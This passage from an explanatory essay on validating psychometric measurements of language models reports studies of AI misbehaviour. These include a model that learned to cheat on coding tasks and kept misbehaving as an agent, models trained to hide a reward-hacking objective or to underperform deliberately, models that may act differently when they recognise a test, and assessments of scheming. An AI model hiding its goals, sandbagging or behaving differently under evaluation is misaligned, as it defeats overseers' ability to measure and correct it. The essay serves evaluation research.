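Verbosity is a partial exception, at 0.40. Models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was 0.12), but they tended to offer more unrequested help (0.35).

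Twenty-five models, several from the same families, are too few to say much about any one property. When the true correlation is zero, chance produces a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction about one time in 20, and this study tested five properties. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The mean correlation across the five properties is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate relationship on average.

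Another possible explanation for the result is that models answer surveys differently from how they answer users. The cause would then be the survey format rather than self-description itself. A researcher who wants to predict how models treat users would have the same problem either way.

### The ceiling set by unreliable ratings

Some of the gap between self-description and behaviour could be noise in the ratings. Random error adds to the variation in each measure but not to what the two measures have in common, so it pulls their correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman gave the formula in 1904:

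observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is a ceiling on what a researcher can observe. For verbosity, people's ratings had a reliability of 0.31. Contreras's questionnaire gave almost the same scores on repeated runs, so we can treat its reliability as 1, which makes the ceiling √0.31, or 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects for the noise:

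0.40 / 0.56 = 0.71

For guardedness, the same correction only changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. After correction, four of the five properties still have correlations between −0.18 and 0.26, so noisy ratings don't explain the gap. The ratings also contained enough information to detect a relationship, since the judges' correlation with people averaged 0.51 across the five properties, more than three-quarters of the average ceiling of about 0.66.

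The correction has to be applied to the margin of error too. For verbosity, this gives an interval from −0.32 to 1.26, which extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. This wider interval still leaves out the uncertainty in the reliability estimate. A corrected correlation should therefore appear alongside the uncorrected one.

Spearman's formula also corrects only for random error. If every rater mistook long replies for responsive ones, their ratings would be highly reliable and the ceiling would be close to 1. The correction would then change almost nothing, even though the ratings measured length rather than responsiveness.

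### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Questionnaires written for people have a related problem. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

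The first component captured 47.1% of the variation, as much as 21 unrelated questionnaires would contribute. The second captured 12.0%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component above 0.5 in absolute value, and the correlation was above 0.9 for the questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers. A researcher who used only the empathy questionnaire would report differences in empathy between models, even though most of those differences also appear on questionnaires about other things.

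Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how much it tends to give socially desirable answers. To test the first idea, they told the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming to have them. The models then disagreed much less on some questions. A score that gave most weight to those questions correlated at 0.86 with the component.

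Three psychology interns also rated 300 of the questions on six properties. Models high on the component tended to agree more with questions about inner life and less with flattering ones, and both patterns held after allowing for the other ratings. Together the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly questions correlate with the component. Nobody has measured how much of the component itself the interpretation explains, which is a different quantity.

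So the interpretation has some support but leaves most of the pattern unexplained. A general tendency to agree, which none of the six ratings covers, plausibly contributes to the pattern, given how much response bias distorts other questionnaires. It can't fully explain the pattern, because agreement with some questions falls as the component rises. The 47.1% figure also applies to one summary score per questionnaire, and would probably be lower for the full set of answers, which vary in ways the summaries leave out.

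### Agreement between different methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed using two tests of validity together. Different methods of measuring the same property should agree, and measures of different properties should not agree just because they use the same method.

Contreras's questionnaire fails the first test, which requires no data on behaviour. Its rated statements and four-option scenarios covered the same habits, but the rankings of the 25 models from the two formats had an average correlation of −0.07.

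Agreement between methods is convincing only if they don't share errors. On responsiveness, self-description had a correlation of 0.53 with the model judges but only 0.18 with people. The correlation between the judges and people was 0.59, so if a single property accounted for all the agreement between the three measures, self-description and people should have a correlation of at least 0.53 × 0.59, or 0.31. The lower value of 0.18 suggests that models' self-descriptions and model judges share something that people's ratings lack, perhaps a trained idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Length and formatting didn't account for it. With 25 models this could still be chance, since the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.04) and is one of five that Contreras could have found. But a researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have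 concluded that it worked for responsiveness.

### Separation from other properties

A score can agree with other measures because they all reflect a broader property, most often general ability. An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter raises this possibility about a benchmark that scores models' concern for animals. Among six models, those that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to score higher on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles. Solving puzzles has no obvious connection to concern for animals, but both tests may reward working out what the question's author wants. The essay rightly calls this weak evidence, since a correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

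When there are enough models, a partial correlation can remove the influence of a third property C from the correlation between A and B:

(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Suppose a sycophancy test has a correlation of 0.5 with sycophantic behaviour, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with general ability. The partial correlation between the test and the behaviour, controlling for ability, is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.02. The test would therefore be almost useless for predicting which of two equally able models is more sycophantic. It would have some use for comparing a weak model with a strong one, but a test of ability would work just as well.

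### Prediction of new behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values on 17 models. The tests were related to one another much as they are in people, and the three correlations below all had the expected sign. Sexism scores rose with racism scores (0.47), respect for authority rose with a protective kind of sexism (0.43), and hostile sexism fell as concern for fairness rose (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so these results are weaker support than they look.

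The researchers then gave the models tasks that could reveal these attitudes. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words to measure how much the letters relied on stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race. For moral values, they advised people on everyday dilemmas. At best, the test scores were weakly related to behaviour in the expected direction. For sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth.

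A plausible explanation is that models learn in training to reject offensive opinions, and a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers that response while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each attitude, and a different task might have matched the scores better. Still, the tests were related to one another as expected, so checking those relationships didn't reveal the failure.

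The new behaviour also has to come from the setting the researcher cares about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and went on to misbehave more widely. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it look well-behaved in chat tests, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. A chat test would have predicted its behaviour in further chat tests well. The study of utilities and effort described earlier found a similar gap between models' choices and their work.

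### Change under an intervention

All of these checks compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once. A researcher can instead change the property in one model and see whether the score changes too. Kaplan did this with two small open models by training them further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Earlier work had shown that such training makes models misbehave on unrelated subjects too.

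The questions covered self-interest (whether a model takes resources its task doesn't need), acceptance of being stopped or modified, and harmful requests. The first two topics had 30 questions each, and each question had six wordings. Kaplan treated the six wordings of a question as one cluster.

The experiment began with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between the sets is noise, and Kaplan found no more than chance would produce. Many studies skip this step. Kaplan gives the example of a study that reports a rise in misbehaviour from 0.4% to 0.9% after training. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting a rise that small would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model.

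The next test used models trained on advice of which a known share, from none to all, was harmful. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, and its effect was far larger than that of correct advice. The comparison with correct advice is important because further training of any kind might have changed the models. A single score averaged over all the questions would have missed the effect.

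Llama 3.1 8B answers immediately, and its scores worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. Qwen3.5-9B writes out its reasoning first, and its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, even though readings of its internal activity moved steadily throughout. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, Qwen's answers also shifted steadily.

Kaplan concludes that reasoning hid a change that had already happened. The original score was correct if the target is how the model behaves with reasoning on, because that behaviour had hardly changed, but it did not reflect a real change if the target is how the model behaves under any setting its users might choose. The definition of the quantity should therefore include the reasoning setting. Kaplan advises testing safety with reasoning both on and off.

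If the score doesn't change after an intervention, the test may be insensitive, or the training may not have changed the property. A change in the score doesn't prove that the estimate is valid, because training on harmful advice could also change a model's tone or confidence. The researcher should check that scores for unrelated properties stay the same.

### Recovering properties that researchers planted

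Training a model to have the property removes much of this doubt, because the researcher knows what a good method should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams of auditors examined a model that had a hidden objective and had been trained to conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning rewards in ways the developers didn't intend. Three of the four teams found it. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

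Such contests need auditors who don't know the answer, so nobody can repeat them with the same people. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the auditors with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models. The behaviours include deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair was trained more strongly against admitting the behaviour.

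The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the chat format.

Results depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against admitting it, and 22.2% for models that learned it from conversations and were trained more strongly. The same tool could also help with some behaviours and hurt with others. Summaries from Petri, the audit tool described earlier, raised the number of runs that found deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number that found a hidden concern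 for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Success on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

These success rates are probably higher than they would be for behaviours that arise naturally. Training on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that are fairly easy to find, and ten guesses is generous. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model. Some tools elicited confessions to faults the models didn't have.

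Finding a behaviour is easier than measuring how strong it is. To validate a sycophancy score, a researcher could train copies of one model to give in to users at several rates, include some unmodified copies, and check that the score ranks them all correctly.

### Models that recognise a test

A test score describes how a model behaves in use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. It might not if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The newsletter essay offers a useful rule of thumb, which is to ask whether knowing about the test would help the model's score. Knowing wouldn't help much with a physics problem, but it could with a question about honesty. Even so, a model that recognises an ability test might cheat or deliberately do badly.

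The size of the error depends on two things. Let *p* be the share of test questions that the model takes for a test, and *q* the share of ordinary conversations that it mistakes for one. Suppose it gives way to mistaken users at the rate *r*ₜ when it thinks it is being tested and *r*ᵤ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings,

measured rate − rate in use = (*p* − *q*)(*r*ₜ − *r*ᵤ)

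With *p* = 80%, *q* = 20%, *r*ₜ = 10% and *r*ᵤ = 40%, the measured rate is 16%, while the rate in use is 34%. This error is shared across questions, so asking more of the same kind would leave the gap at 18 points. If the model recognises tests but behaves no differently in them, the second factor and the error are both zero.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked to. They used 746 conversations and agent sessions, 413 of them from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at ranking tests above real cases, where guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

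These measurements also have problems. A fixed set of questions chosen for one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08, more than half of the whole range of 0.13. Wording mattered even more for single questions. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 hardly ever chose "test" when asked about the motive for an interaction, but nearly always did when asked where the interaction came from.

Li and colleagues measure only whether models can recognise tests, and the evidence on whether models behave differently when they do is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But what models say may be a poor guide to what they have recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found, in each of six open models, a pattern of internal activity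 that separates tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal pattern and what the model wrote was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six a random pattern correlated more strongly.

The internal measure may partly detect the subject and style of the test questions, which differ from those of ordinary chat. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Frequent remarks about testing are a clearer warning. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

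Comparing a model before and after training removes the error only if how well the model recognises tests, and how that affects its answers, stay the same. They may not, because in two of the open models the internal pattern became clearer after instruction tuning. Kaplan offers a partial check that other researchers could copy, which is to compare the questions that looked most like tests with the rest. The test-like questions showed no less change after harmful training, though one would expect them to show less if the model hid the change whenever it recognised a test. Kaplan accepts that this doesn't rule the problem out.

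### Combining evidence that shares an assumption

Every validity test has weaknesses, so researchers usually rely on several. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that combining tests can itself produce false confidence. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research used to decide whether the next AI system is safe. That research ends with an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

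Bowkis and colleagues argue that anyone who treats the studies as independent will be too sure of the result, even if no single study is wrong. Each study has some uncertainty, and the uncertainties are correlated because the studies share methods and assumptions, the agents share training, and human reviewers share blind spots. They imagine ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave, so all ten would fail if that theory were wrong.

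Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before the research, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe (80%) as if it is scheming (40%). Ten independent papers would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a reassuring result is 80% likely either way. The odds rise by a factor of only

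0.8¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) = 9.9

and the chance of scheming is 9.2%. It stays above 9% however many papers the agents write, because no number of papers that assume the theory can test it.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument doesn't show how badly real safety assessments are affected, because nobody knows how likely the shared assumptions are to fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some correlations are easy to spot, such as those between two papers that use the same technique, while others will be unknown. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Relying on a few key papers makes the correlations simpler, but then we have to trust someone to choose the papers.

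The same reasoning applies to a much smaller claim, such as the claim that a questionnaire measures deference. Five supporting correlations that all depend on one model judge provide little more evidence than one. Checking the questionnaire against human ratings and testing it on a model trained to be deferential would add far more, because these checks are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### What a report has to disclose

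Readers can't judge an estimate of a hidden property unless the report includes:

- the definition of the quantity, with the model version, system prompt and reasoning setting;
- all the questions, including any that the researcher dropped and why;
- the number of independent questions, the number of runs, and the answers to each question;
- who or what scored the answers, and how often a trusted check disagreed;
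- reliability, together with an estimate of response bias;
- correlations with other methods, with other properties and with new behaviour, giving the number of models and the figures before any correction;
- the result of a null test, and the smallest real change the test could detect;
- how often the model recognises the questions as a test;
- the assumptions, judges and data that several pieces of evidence share.
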